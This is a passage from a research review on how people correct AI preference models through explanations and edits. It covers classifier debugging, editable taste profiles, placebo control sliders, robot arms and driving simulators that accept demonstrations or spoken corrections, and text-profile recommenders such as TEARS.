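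It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. The full program both showed people the classifier's important words and let them change those words. A third group that could enter important words without seeing the classifier's list would have separated the two effects. On a test of how the classifier worked, people with the full program scored 15.8 out of 24 and the others 10.4. But only the first group had a list of important words beside them during the test, which must have made some answers easier. People with higher scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Most people in both groups missed that the size of a folder also affects the prediction, although the full program showed this in a chart for every message.

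### Finding words for a preference model

EluciDebug's reasoning was easy to put into words because its features were words. It also had a correct answer to learn, since whether a message is about hockey does not depend on who reads it. Wojtowicz and colleagues at MIT developed Weights to words to identify which feature drove a choice. Their method is designed for personal preferences and for models whose features are thousands of unnamed numbers.

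The software first builds a vocabulary for the subject. For films, it draws 100 pairs from 100 films, some pairs very similar and others very different. A language model lists five reasons someone might choose each film in a pair, phrased as general tastes, such as a liking for slow-building tension. It then merges overlapping reasons and condenses them into ten named dimensions, including humour, emotional depth and visual spectacle.

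Next, the language model compares films two at a time and judges which has more of each quality. The software asks about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discards any answer that changes. A logistic model turns the remaining judgements into scores for every film on humour, action and the other qualities. Finally, a regression finds the combination of the original 4,096 numbers that best reproduces each set of scores. The resulting preference model has ten named weights.

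The vocabulary limits what people can correct. For example, someone who picks films for their favourite actor will find no line about actors to edit. The ten dimensions account for only about 15 per cent of the variation between films, but a model restricted to them predicted people's choices about as well as one restricted to the ten unnamed directions along which the films vary most.

After each choice, the program shows the three dimensions on which the chosen and rejected films differed most, relative to how much films usually differ on each. It words each inference on a five-step scale, based on the size and direction of the difference: the person would "prefer to skip" the quality, isn't into it, is indifferent to it, likes it or loves it. These inferences reflect only the latest choice, so someone who picks a broad comedy over a sombre drama may read that they love humour even if their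 previous ten choices suggested the opposite.

The experiments tested two ways of editing. Some participants could only affirm or remove each line, while others could move it to any of the five levels. The program converts each level to a number, with indifference at zero, and averages the numbers for each dimension across all its appearances. A removed line counts as zero.

Removing a line lets a participant cancel a wrong inference but not express a dislike. Suppose that "love" is worth 1.5, "like" 0.7 and "aren't into" −0.7, and that humour appears three times, as "love", "like" and "love". If she affirms the first two lines and removes the third, which then counts as 0, the average is 0.73. If she can choose levels and changes the third line to "aren't into", the average is 0.50.

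The ten averages form an edited profile. After rescaling it to match the size of the weights learned from choices alone, the program looks for the ten weights that make the following total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the edited profile)²

The first term is large when the weights make the person's actual choices improbable. The second discourages extreme weights. The third pulls the weights towards the edited profile, so μ controls how much the edits count relative to the choices. In Bayesian terms, the profile is a prior, which has no effect when μ is zero.

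### How much the edits improved predictions

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people read pairs of actions in moral dilemmas and chose the more ethical or understandable action in each pair. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch at that moment. Everyone made 20 choices after five practice rounds that taught them the dimensions. A third of each sample saw no inferences, a third could affirm or remove them, and a third could choose levels.

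To measure held-out accuracy, the experimenters set aside each of a person's choices in turn, fitted the weights to the rest and checked whether the model predicted the missing one. They used the group that saw no inferences to test the vocabulary. In that group, the ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. They used the other two groups to test whether edits improved the model further.

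| Experiment and type of edit | Change in accuracy, tuned settings | Change in accuracy, settings used live | Preference for the edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

Accuracy is the change in percentage points from the same ten-dimension model without edits. One choice out of 20 equals five points, so even the largest gain is less than one extra correct prediction per person. The first column shows a reliable improvement in three of the four groups, all except the film group that could only affirm or remove.

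These figures depend on how much weight the program is set to give the edits. To avoid overstating the gain by tuning and testing on the same people, the team divided the participants into five groups, chose the settings on four of them, and measured the gain on the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. The first column therefore estimates what a new participant would gain if the designers had already run a pilot with similar people.

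During the experiment, the participants' web browsers ran the program with settings that nobody had tuned for accuracy. These settings gave the edits a lot of influence, with μ at 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films, but later tuning for dilemmas favoured much lower values. With the live settings, only the group that affirmed or removed inferences about dilemmas showed a gain clearly distinguishable from zero. A developer who guessed how much weight to give the edits would probably get results closer to this second column.

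The largest gain, 4.5 points after tuning, exceeds what the paper treats as an upper limit. That limit, 2.5 points for affirming and removing, came from a separate search for the best settings on all the dilemma data. The discrepancy likely arises because the separate search kept λ at 0.01, while the tuning usually chose 0.001. A smaller λ restrains extreme weights less, which may hurt the model without edits more than the one with them, since the edited profile also restrains the weights. Part of the 4.5 points could then reflect worse performance by the model without edits.

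The experiments also lack a comparison with a model that uses the program's suggestions without showing them to anyone. Even when a participant simply affirms every suggestion, the suggestions form a profile that affects the weights. The comparison would show how much of the gain came from people's judgement.

People's edits seem to have been less informative than the team expected. The team also ran the procedure on simulated participants, which were programs that had known preferences and made an editing error 10 per cent of the time. With the live settings, choosing levels on dilemmas improved predictions by 5.7 points for the simulated participants and 1.1 points for real people. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that real people may consistently overstate some of their preferences and understate others, which random errors would not reproduce.

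### Why the gain fades

Edits helped most early on in these experiments. The formula makes this almost inevitable, because each new choice adds to the misfit term while the pull towards the edited profile stays the same.

As a rough guide, if two films differ by one unit on a dimension and the model rates them equally likely to be picked, the logistic formula gives that choice a strength of 0.25 in setting the weight. With μ at 1, four such choices count as much as the edited profile. After 20 choices, the profile has only a sixth of the influence. More editing does not offset this, because the program averages the edits. Sixty edits have no more influence than three, though their average may be more reliable.

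EluciDebug does the opposite in the same situation, strengthening each edit as examples accumulate. Letting edits fade makes sense for predicting what someone will choose next, because 20 real choices are good evidence and an early edit may have been careless. It suits lasting instructions much less well, because a person who has told a film service that they are not into violence will not expect that instruction to weaken as they watch more films.

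### Preferring a profile that predicts no better

At the end of the session, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one from the model that used their edits and one from the model that did not. Each listed the qualities the person supposedly valued most and least. The program randomised which summary appeared on the left and did not say which was which. The last column of the table gives the average preference on a six-point scale, with positive numbers favouring the edited version. All four groups preferred the edited version, about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas.

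For films, this preference had little to do with accuracy. People who affirmed or removed lines clearly preferred the edited summary, although their edits did not improve held-out accuracy under either the tuned or the live settings. People who chose levels had the strongest preference. Their edits improved accuracy by 2.6 points under the tuned settings, but the summary they judged was made with the live settings, under which the gain was 0.5 points and not statistically reliable.

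Participants may have preferred the summary that reflected their answers because they recognized those answers in it. They had just spent several minutes approving and rejecting statements about themselves. The edits might also have captured something real that the accuracy measure missed. The film question was about what participants wanted to watch "right now", and a person can love historical dramas without wanting to watch one at that moment.

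A further test gives the second explanation some support. Each participant rated one prediction from each model, usually for pairs of films or actions on which the models disagreed, which are the pairs where editing makes a difference. All four groups rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate. But participants saw each prediction before giving their opinion, and they rated each model only once. Asking them to choose before seeing the prediction would have been a stricter test.

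If a profile appears under someone's name on a settings page, it matters that the person accepts it as a fair description. But their acceptance doesn't show whether editing the profile improves a company's recommendations.

### Controls that do nothing

Each participant in that comparison had used one editing panel and then judged two models, so the pleasure of having a control cannot explain why they favoured one model. Few satisfaction ratings rule out that explanation. *The Illusion of Control*, the 2018 study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, found that settings raised satisfaction whether or not they worked. It used a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were. The fake version only shuffled the feed, yet when a post did not fit the setting, participants readily found reasons to think it did.

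However, shuffling might have improved the feed, for instance by bringing up posts that people would not otherwise have reached. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, repeated the experiment with 762 adults chosen to represent the United States population. Participants browsed a Twitter feed, in chronological or random order, with no slider, a working slider or a fake one. The fake slider raised satisfaction slightly, much less than in the original study. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

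Hsu and colleagues designed the experiment to distinguish four possible causes of greater satisfaction. People might expect the slider to improve the feed and then see what they expected. They might have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction, whatever the click does. They might value having a control even if they never use it. Or they might just like a shuffled feed. Only people who used the slider became more satisfied, which counts against the idea that having a control is enough. Of the four sets of predictions, only those based on expectation held up. However, participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may already have been easier to please.

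If the newer estimate is right, a large rise in satisfaction after a control is introduced is unlikely to be entirely a placebo effect. Small rises, which are common in this field, are ambiguous. For example, people who had edited words in EluciDebug rated their program's helpfulness at 4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3 for the comparison group. That difference could easily come from merely having more controls to use. The F1 scores can't be explained this way, because they measure how accurately the classifier sorts the messages.

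Ratings can also fail to show that a control works. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an experiment by Loecherbach in which people could adjust the diversity of the items in their feed. How diverse they thought the feed was turned out to be unrelated to its actual diversity. A user could therefore ask for more variety, get it, and report that nothing had changed.

One remedy is to give everybody the same editing page but connect it to the recommender for only half of them. This misleads the other half, which Hsu and colleagues consider rarely ethical on a real social media platform. A test without deception would show each person two unlabelled lists of films, one from the model with their edits and one from the model without, and record which film they choose to watch.

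## Experiments with robots that explain themselves or accept spoken corrections

Robot researchers usually decide beforehand what the robot should do, so they can measure whether a correction brought it closer to that behavior. This avoids a weakness of the profile experiments, in which people could prefer an edited profile even if it predicted their choices no better than the original. The drawback is that participants mostly teach the robot preferences that the researchers assigned to them.

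As in the laboratory experiments, participants generally know there is something to correct, so these studies mostly test the later steps of the correction loop. The studies differ in what the robot shows, how the person responds, and how the software uses the response.

### Finding a neglected feature

The coffee-carrying robot of Merker and colleagues asks about features that varied widely across the demonstrations, a method they call ambiguity-sensitive querying.

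For each feature, the software calculates the variance across the demonstrations, which measures how widely the values spread around their average. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 10, 20, 35 and 55 centimetres in four demonstrations. The average is 30, the squared differences from it add up to 1,150, and dividing by three (one less than the number of demonstrations) gives a variance of 383.

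That number is hard to interpret by itself, because on a large table even careful people might take very different paths. The software therefore compares it with the variances typical of simulated movements. Merker and colleagues ran these simulations under many preference models, some of which gave laptop distance a positive weight and some of which ignored it. If a variance of about 383 is eight times as common when the model ignores the laptop, the demonstrations favour the models that ignore it by eight to one.

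The software compares whole sets of features in this way. With four features, there are 16 possible sets of neglected features, including the empty set. For each set, the software multiplies the probabilities of the four observed variances by the set's prior probability. It then picks the set with the highest result. Multiplying the probabilities treats the features as independent, which Merker and colleagues acknowledge is often false. For example, a path that swings wide of the laptop may bring the cup closer to the person.

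Features that nobody cares about also vary a lot. The distance from the cup to a fork changes with every demonstration, and a robot that asked about forks would waste people's time. A language model therefore removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. But if the model removes the distance to a bowl, the robot will never ask about it, even when someone wants coffee kept away from an heirloom bowl.

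### Combining old and new demonstrations

Once the robot has named the neglected feature, the person demonstrates the task again with that feature in mind. If the robot treated the old and new demonstrations alike, the scattered laptop distances in the old ones would keep the weight on that distance too low. The new ones could also mislead the robot, because the person may be so careful about the laptop that they let the cup tilt.

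Merker and colleagues solve this with the separate β for each feature, which represents how consistently the person attends to that feature. For the original demonstrations, the software sets a low β for laptop distance and a high β for the other features. For the new demonstrations, it does the reverse. It then searches for a single set of weights that makes both groups of demonstrations as probable as possible.

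A feature with a low β has little effect on how probable a demonstration is, so the old laptop distances hardly count. If the person now keeps the cup well away from the laptop, the weight on laptop distance rises. If the distances stay scattered even after the robot has just asked about them, the weight stays near zero, which is correct for someone who does not mind. But the robot could not tell this person apart from someone who forgot the request halfway through.

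In simulation, people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one feature, then up to five that attended to it. The robot learned better with this method than when it asked about randomly chosen features. There was less room for improvement when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features often did well on height too.

### Naming the problem or replaying it

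Merker and colleagues then tested the idea on 12 people, who taught a real robot arm by guiding it over a table by hand. Each person worked under three conditions, in an order that varied between people. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first replayed the movement it had learned, so people could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the neglected feature. Under each condition, people gave three demonstrations to correct a robot that had neglected its distance from a person and three to correct one that had neglected the laptop.

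The researchers combined these with a fixed set of original demonstrations, trained a preference model, and scored how well the movements it favoured matched the intended preferences. The score is scaled to the range of quality among the test movements. The score changed by −0.018 without guidance, −0.016 after a replay and +0.021 after an explanation. The advantage of the explanation was statistically reliable but small, since 0.021 is about 2 per cent of the range.

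The conditions also differed in how the robot learned from the demonstrations. Only the explanation condition used the special weighting of old and new demonstrations, because the robot asked people to think about a particular feature only in that condition. When the researchers treated the demonstrations from that condition like ordinary ones, the score changed by −0.017, much as in the other two. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the explanation condition still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant.

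Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from the weighting, so the gain is weaker evidence that an explanation helps people give better demonstrations. The explanation still has a use, since there is no good reason to assume that people were attending to a feature the robot had not named.

The features that the robot had not named varied more after the explanation, as one would expect if participants worried less about them. Participants also reported which features they had emphasised in each of the 24 tasks per condition. They emphasised only the wrong features in one task after an explanation, compared with four without guidance and nine after a replay. Watching the replay apparently led some people to misdiagnose the mistake, perhaps because a movement can look wrong in several ways at once.

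The explanation did not make teaching feel easier. Average workload scores were 25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a replay, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the replay and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked the replay found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from an abstract description. A robot could both replay its movement and name the doubtful feature, but the study did not try this.

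The explanation was also always correct, because the experimenters knew which feature the original demonstrations had neglected. A robot relying on its own detection would sometimes name the wrong one. If it asked about the cup's angle when the neglected feature was distance from the laptop, the software would discount good evidence about the angle and still take the scattered laptop distances to mean that the person didn't care about that distance.

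The study also could not test whether the robot's question distinguishes people who don't care about a feature from people who overlooked it, because the experimenters told participants to care about all four features and reminded them before each condition. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop could then say so instead of carrying a cup across the table three more times.

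### Letting the person explain a push

People can also give explanations to robots. In the experiments by Losey and colleagues, the robot arm had to guess which feature people meant to change when they pushed it. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, lets people say what they mean while they push, but the robot does not explain anything in return.

The main example is a partly self-driving car approaching a construction zone. The driver steers away from the traffic cones, which also takes the car out of the centre of its lane and perhaps towards a puddle. The car might learn from the steering alone that the driver likes puddles. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones!", the intention is much clearer.

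A language model processes the driver's words in two steps. It first marks the features that the words refer to, then estimates how much each feature's weight should change and gives a confidence level for that estimate. In both steps it also receives a description of the scene, the car's current weights and the effect of the driver's steering on each feature. This context helped when one participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", since there was a cone on the road and no coin.

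The program combines the push and the words with this formula, which it applies to each feature separately:

change in weight = (σ² × Δ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

Δ is how much the push changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight inferred from the words. σ², the language variance, is high when the language model's estimate of μ is uncertain. Λ, the attention precision, measures how strongly the weight resists change. It is low for features the words refer to and high for the rest.

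The formula is the solution to a small balancing problem. The program looks for the change d that makes this expression as large as possible:

d × Δ − (Λ/2) × d² − (μ − d)² / (2σ²)

The first term favours moving the weight in the direction of the push. The second discourages large changes, especially to the weights of features nobody mentioned. The third discourages changes that differ from what the words suggest, and has less effect when the language model's output is uncertain.

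Suppose the driver's steering changes both the distance from the cone and the position in the lane by 0.5. This number and the others in the table are invented.

| Feature and words | Λ | σ² | Δ | μ | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, after "Stay away from the cones!" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Lane position, not mentioned | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Cone, after a vague "Stay away!" | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

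With the push alone and a precision of 1, both weights would change by 0.5, so the car would learn as much about the lane as about the cone. The specific instruction nearly doubles the change for the cone and almost eliminates the change for the lane. After the vague instruction, the language model is less confident, and about three quarters of the change comes from the push.

The method can go badly wrong if the language model is confident but mistaken. If it misread the specific instruction as a wish to drive closer to the cone, with μ at −1, the cone's weight would fall by 0.86 even though the driver had steered away. Abi Nader and colleagues assume the model's confidence is reasonably accurate and leave a formal test to future work.

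### Corrections from real drivers

In a pilot study, 12 experts corrected a real robot arm with a joystick-like controller and a microphone. The two versions of the software that used language learned the intended weights more accurately than the version that used pushes alone.

In the main study, 15 non-experts sat at the steering wheel of a driving simulator. They watched an example of the driving style they were supposed to teach, corrected the car as it drove, and then watched what it had learned. Each person used three versions of the software, on three roads. One version learned from steering alone, one from words alone, and one from both. The words-only version still gave the language model information about the steering, but left the steering out of the final calculation.

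The average error was 0.46 with both kinds of correction, 0.58 with steering alone and 0.57 with words alone. Combining them reduced the error by about a fifth, and both differences were statistically significant. In tests with simulated people, Abi Nader and colleagues had reported reductions of more than 70 per cent.

In simulation, words alone had also worked about as well as words and steering together. The simulated people used phrases such as "Steer clear of the cone", most of which pointed fairly directly to one of the car's features. Real participants often named a manoeuvre instead, such as moving to the right lane. They could have wanted to avoid a cone, a puddle or another car, and the steering gave the program more evidence about which. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the words reduced the effect of the mistake.

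Participants rated the combined version 3.83 for understandability on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.03 for steering alone. They also found it more collaborative and ranked it first overall. It was not reliably easier to use or more predictable, and all three versions scored below the middle of the scale on both measures.

Slow processing may be a problem outside a simulator. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each instruction took roughly three to six seconds in total. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels between 40 and 80 metres in that time, so an instruction about one cone might not take effect until the next. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models running on the device could cut the delay to under a second.

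The car also never told drivers how it had interpreted their words, so they could discover a misinterpretation only from its later driving. The car could state its interpretation, for example that it would keep further from cones but stay in the same position in the lane, so that the driver could correct a mistake before it affected the driving.

### Showing what would have worked

Naming a feature is easy when the robot's preference model is a short list of named features. But many robots learn to turn camera images directly into movements, so there may be no list to consult when something goes wrong. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot that learned in the factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. At home, its owner asks for a glass mug and the robot crashes into the coffee table, which the owner might reasonably assume caused the failure.

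In their method, the owner demonstrates the correct movement once. The software then edits the robot's view of the scene, changing details such as an object's colour or shape, or removing an object. It runs the robot in each edited scene and looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot's actions closely match the demonstration at every step. If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough, the owner sees the robot fetching a ceramic mug. This is a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed.

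The robot then asks whether the mug's material should matter. If the owner says no, the software makes many copies of the demonstration, changing the mug's material in each but keeping the movements the same, and trains the robot on all of them. If the owner wanted a mug and considers the glass object a cup, the material does matter, and the software makes no copies. The software can find the detail that made the robot fail, but it needs the owner to say whether that detail should affect the robot's behavior.

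People are poor at finding such details by themselves. In a pilot study, five people watched failures in a simulated tabletop task and tried to name the causes, and none did better than chance. In the main study, 20 people each answered questions about 12 tasks in three simulated settings. The simplest was a grid with a coloured goal, and the most complicated was a tabletop with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. For each task, the participant watched the robot fail and named a cause, then watched the counterfactual and answered again.

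In all three settings, people identified the cause more accurately after seeing the counterfactual (p < 0.001 in each), and the improvement was largest on the tabletop. People always answered first without the counterfactual, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. But a second guess is unlikely to account for most of it, because there were so many shapes and colours to choose from.

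Peng and colleagues also gave some participants goals for which the changed detail mattered. For instance, a participant whose goal was to send the robot to the blue object might see a counterfactual in which it reached a red one. Participants correctly rejected such counterfactuals 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent of cases, they would have taught the robot to ignore a detail that mattered. Because the software turns one answer into many training examples, such a mistake could spread to every colour on the list.

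The study tested the effect on the robot's behaviour only indirectly, because a program gave the correct demonstrations instead of the participants. The researchers then retrained the robot using the right detail as often as participants had identified it, and a random detail otherwise. The robot learned faster at the accuracy participants reached with counterfactuals than at the accuracy they reached without them. The software needs a list of everything in the scene that might matter and a way to edit each item convincingly, which would be hard to provide for a cluttered kitchen. It also treats each detail as either irrelevant or fixed, so an owner cannot specify that blue and green are fine but red is not.

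### Correcting what a household robot believes

A household robot can also make mistakes because it is wrong about where things are or what they are for. *Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Daruna, Das and Chernova, 2022) gives the example of a robot that looks for coffee in the refrigerator. When its owner asks why, it answers that food is stored in the refrigerator and coffee is a food. The owner can then tell it that the coffee is in the pantry. This corrects a fact rather than a preference, although where a family keeps its coffee depends on its preferences.

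The robot stores its knowledge as short statements linking two things, such as a cup and the action of filling it. A model infers missing statements from embeddings of every object and relation. These embeddings are as unreadable as those in a news feed, so the software trains a small decision tree to imitate the model's predictions about similar statements, then turns the relevant branches into a sentence.

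An explanation made this way can misrepresent the model it describes. Daruna and colleagues measured how well the tree reproduced the model's judgements, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The tree scored 98.9, compared with 87.9 for an earlier method, but it may still reach the same judgements as the model in a different way.

The type of explanation also has to suit the question. In a study with 33 people, those who asked what an action was for tended to prefer an answer about the robot's goal, such as that it took the scrubber to scrub the table. Those who asked why the robot believed something about an object tended to prefer an answer listing the supporting facts. The preferences differed reliably between the two questions in 11 of 15 situations. This matters for correction because an answer about the goal does not reveal whether the robot has a false belief about scrubbers.

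To test corrections, the researchers corrupted 30 per cent of the robot's facts, producing errors such as the claim that sponges are for microwaving. Eighteen people recruited online read explanations based on the corrupted facts. For each supporting fact, they chose the most correct version from a list that included "None of the above". They were right 86.6 per cent of the time.

However, each answer counted in that figure is the majority vote of three people, and one householder would probably be less accurate. If people made mistakes independently and each question had one right and one wrong answer, a majority accuracy of 86.6 per cent would correspond to about 77 per cent for one person. This is only a rough guide, because the real questions had more options.

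The researchers then corrected 86.6 per cent of the corrupted facts themselves, retrained the model and had a simulated robot attempt 500 cleaning tasks in which objects had changed or moved. The robot succeeded in 250 of them, up from 187 before the corrections, and stopped trying to dust with a radio. A robot that simply repeated the plan it had been shown succeeded in only nine.

These results show how much a robot could gain if people corrected nearly all of its false beliefs, which in this dataset would take well over a thousand corrections. The participants also saw only explanations of inferences the researchers already knew were wrong, whereas a householder would have to find the errors among many correct beliefs. Daruna and colleagues had no comparison group that corrected the facts without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations helped.

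### Two-way value alignment

Someone teaching a robot should choose examples that correct its current misunderstandings, which requires knowing what they are. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) points out that people may find it hard to keep track of these misunderstandings, especially as the robot keeps learning, and so proposes that the robot regularly report its current preference model to the person.

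Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, built a cooperative game based on two-way communication. A person directs a team of robot scouts that have several goals, and only the person knows how important each goal is. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), the scouts begin each round by proposing a plan and explaining it in a way that reveals their current estimate of the person's priorities. The person responds, and the scouts update the estimate before their next proposal.

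The scouts assume that the person is trying to be a helpful teacher, which lets them learn more from each response. If the person rejects one of three proposals, for instance, they presumably chose the rejection that tells the scouts most about their mistake. This assumption could mislead the scouts when the person is distracted or choosing roughly at random.

*Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), reports that the scouts' estimates matched people's priorities as early as a quarter of the way through the game. People took until about halfway through to understand the scouts' priorities accurately, so early in the game they were giving feedback to robots they did not yet understand well.

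Those figures measure how quickly the two sides came to understand each other. On their own, they do not show how much the explanations contributed, since people could also learn about the scouts from the plans the scouts proposed. The 25 per cent figure is also qualified by "as early as", so it may describe a favourable case more than a typical one.

Communication in both directions can also reveal problems with the person's instructions. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked people to draw traffic rules for robots on a map of an industrial site, including one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. People may not realise that a small area to avoid can force a robot into a long detour. The software therefore showed them pairs of routes, some of which broke a rule but saved time, and learned from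 their choices how much each rule mattered to them.

Nearly everyone accepted some of the alternatives. After at most 20 choices per person, the robots' performance had improved by 14 per cent on average, with the largest gains for people whose original rules had slowed the robots most. Wilde and colleagues measured performance by how quickly the robots finished their tasks, and speed may not be what people care about most. But the participants chose the faster routes after seeing which rules those routes broke, so the revised rules probably reflected their wishes better than the original ones did.

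Merker's explanation tells people what the robot is unsure about by naming the laptop. Showing two routes usefully adds what an answer would lead to. A person who asks a robot to keep well away from the laptop might settle for less distance after seeing the robot carry the coffee around the far end of the table.

### From the laboratory to the home

None of these studies tested a robot in anyone's home. Only 24 of the participants described here corrected a real robot arm: 12 in the study by Merker and colleagues and 12 experts in the QuickLAP pilot. Both groups worked on simple carrying tasks with a fixed set of objects. The other main results come from a driving simulator, simulated grids and tabletops, an online questionnaire, a scouting game and a map of an industrial site. The earlier experiments in which people pushed a robot arm also took place in a laboratory.

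Objects come and go in a home, so the robot cannot rely on a fixed list of features. Two people may also want different things from the same robot. The experiments were short, while a correction at home might have to last for months. Perhaps the largest difference is that nobody at home shows the owner the ideal path before asking for a correction. The owner may not know how close to the laptop is too close until the robot has carried a few cups past it.

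Wilson, Gilpin and Rabkina (2020), in *A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation*, describe a design for a home robot that helps a person sort pills for the week. If the person asks why a pill belongs in the morning compartment, the robot explains that they have physical therapy at one o'clock and prefer to take the medicine a few hours before exercise. Because the explanation states the preference, the person can correct it by saying they would rather take the pill closer to the appointment. The robot would also have to distinguish preferences from medical instructions, since the person can choose between two acceptable times but should not be able to persuade the robot to ignore a prescription.

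Wilson and colleagues worked through an example but did not test the robot on users, and they left learning from people's replies to future work. Robots that help people eat may offer an earlier chance to study corrections in daily life. Abi Nader and colleagues cite two 2025 projects that designed feeding robots for use outside the laboratory. Meals are a good test because they happen several times a day and only the person eating can say whether a bite came too soon.

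## Tests with simulated users and stored data

Much of the evidence on editable profiles in recommenders comes from experiments without human participants. Researchers take stored records of what people watched or read, have a program write a profile for each person and then edit it, and measure how the recommendations change. The researchers decide what each simulated user wants, so they know which way the ranking should move. A program can also make thousands of edits, which lets researchers compare many designs before testing any with people.

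These tests cover the last two steps of the correction loop, in which the system updates its preference model and then changes its behavior. A program detects the error and writes the instruction in place of a person.

Many of these recommenders follow a proposal in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) to represent a user's preferences in ordinary language. Commercial systems have since adopted the idea. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes text profiles used alongside behavioural embeddings in production, and Meta has added editable interests to Instagram.

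### From an edited sentence to a new ranking

Penaloza, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, describe a recommender of that name for films and books. A language model reads up to 50 of a user's ratings, with the titles and genres, and writes a summary of roughly 170 words. Its instructions are to leave out titles and ratings, so the summary describes tastes, such as a liking for a certain kind of plot. A text encoder turns the summary into an embedding. A second network turns the ratings themselves into another embedding, as an ordinary recommender would, and TEARS blends the two:

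blend = α × summary embedding + (1 − α) × history embedding

A final network, the decoder, converts the blend into a score for every film in the catalogue. The scores depend entirely on the summary when α is 1 and not at all when α is 0, so at 0 a user's edits to the summary don't change the recommendations.

In an invented example, a user's summary mentions "funny films and violent thrillers", and he replaces "violent thrillers" with "quiet dramas". His history alone would give a certain thriller a score of 2 and a certain drama 0.5, while the edited summary alone would give the thriller 0 and the drama 2. If scores blended the way embeddings do, which is only roughly true of a neural network, the ranking would depend on α as follows.

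| α | Thriller | Drama | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Thriller |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.88 | Thriller |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | Drama |
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | Drama |

The order changes when α is about 0.43. Below that, the edit narrows the gap but the thriller still ranks first, and the user may well conclude that the edit had no effect.

Penaloza and colleagues suggest that either the designer or the user could set α. In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search*, Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues (2025) leave a similar decision to the software. Their search engine keeps an editable memory of the user, and a separate model estimates whether a query needs personal information, so the engine asks for the user's help only when the answer would matter.

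### How far simulated edits moved the rankings

Adding the summaries to the behavioural data made TEARS slightly more accurate. Penaloza and colleagues built each summary from a user's older ratings and checked how highly the system ranked films that the user later rated four stars or more. On MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, one version scored 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.260 for the same recommender without summaries. But on Netflix data, simple counts of the genres in a user's history helped about as much as the summaries.

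In the largest edit they simulated, GPT-4 identified the user's most and least favoured genres and swapped them in the summary. The researchers then measured how much of the top 20 each genre occupied, giving more weight to higher positions. A film in first place counts 1, one in second place 0.63, and one in twentieth place 0.23. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so a genre that fills the list scores 1.

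For one version tested on MovieLens with α at 1, the previously least favoured genre rose by 0.74 and the old favourite fell by 0.47. These large changes depended on a training step that pulls each user's two embeddings towards each other, so that the decoder can read both in the same way. Without that step, the rise was 0.41 and the fall was 0.26.

Recommendations respond most to edits when they are based only on the summary, but accuracy peaked at intermediate values of α, presumably because a history contains details that a short summary misses. Giving edits their full effect therefore makes recommendations somewhat less accurate for users who never edit anything.

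Smaller edits had smaller effects. For each user, the researchers picked a film or book that TEARS had ranked between 100th and 500th. GPT-4 described its plot or themes in five words and worked them into one sentence of the user's summary. The item typically climbed by tens of places, but the user will probably still never see an item that moves from 300th to 250th.

These results come from 2024, when the team used GPT-4-turbo to write the summaries and a much smaller model to encode them. Newer models might encode an edit better, but α would still limit the edit's influence.

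### Asking for less

The third TEARS test added a short request, such as "More action movies" or "Less action movies", to a user's behavioural data. Requests for more worked in the intended direction, but requests for less were much harder because mentioning a genre at all tended to raise films of that genre. To get round this, Penaloza and colleagues subtracted the embedding of a negative request from the user's history instead of adding it. A real product would first need to recognise which requests are negative.

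In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with more unusual requests. They took 19 film genres and 75 content warnings from a website where viewers report, for instance, whether a dog dies in the film. For each simulated user, a language model wrote a profile from 50 films the user had reviewed. They then added a sentence to the profile saying that the user did or did not want films of a certain kind. The recommender ranked 100 similarly popular films, half of which were of that kind.

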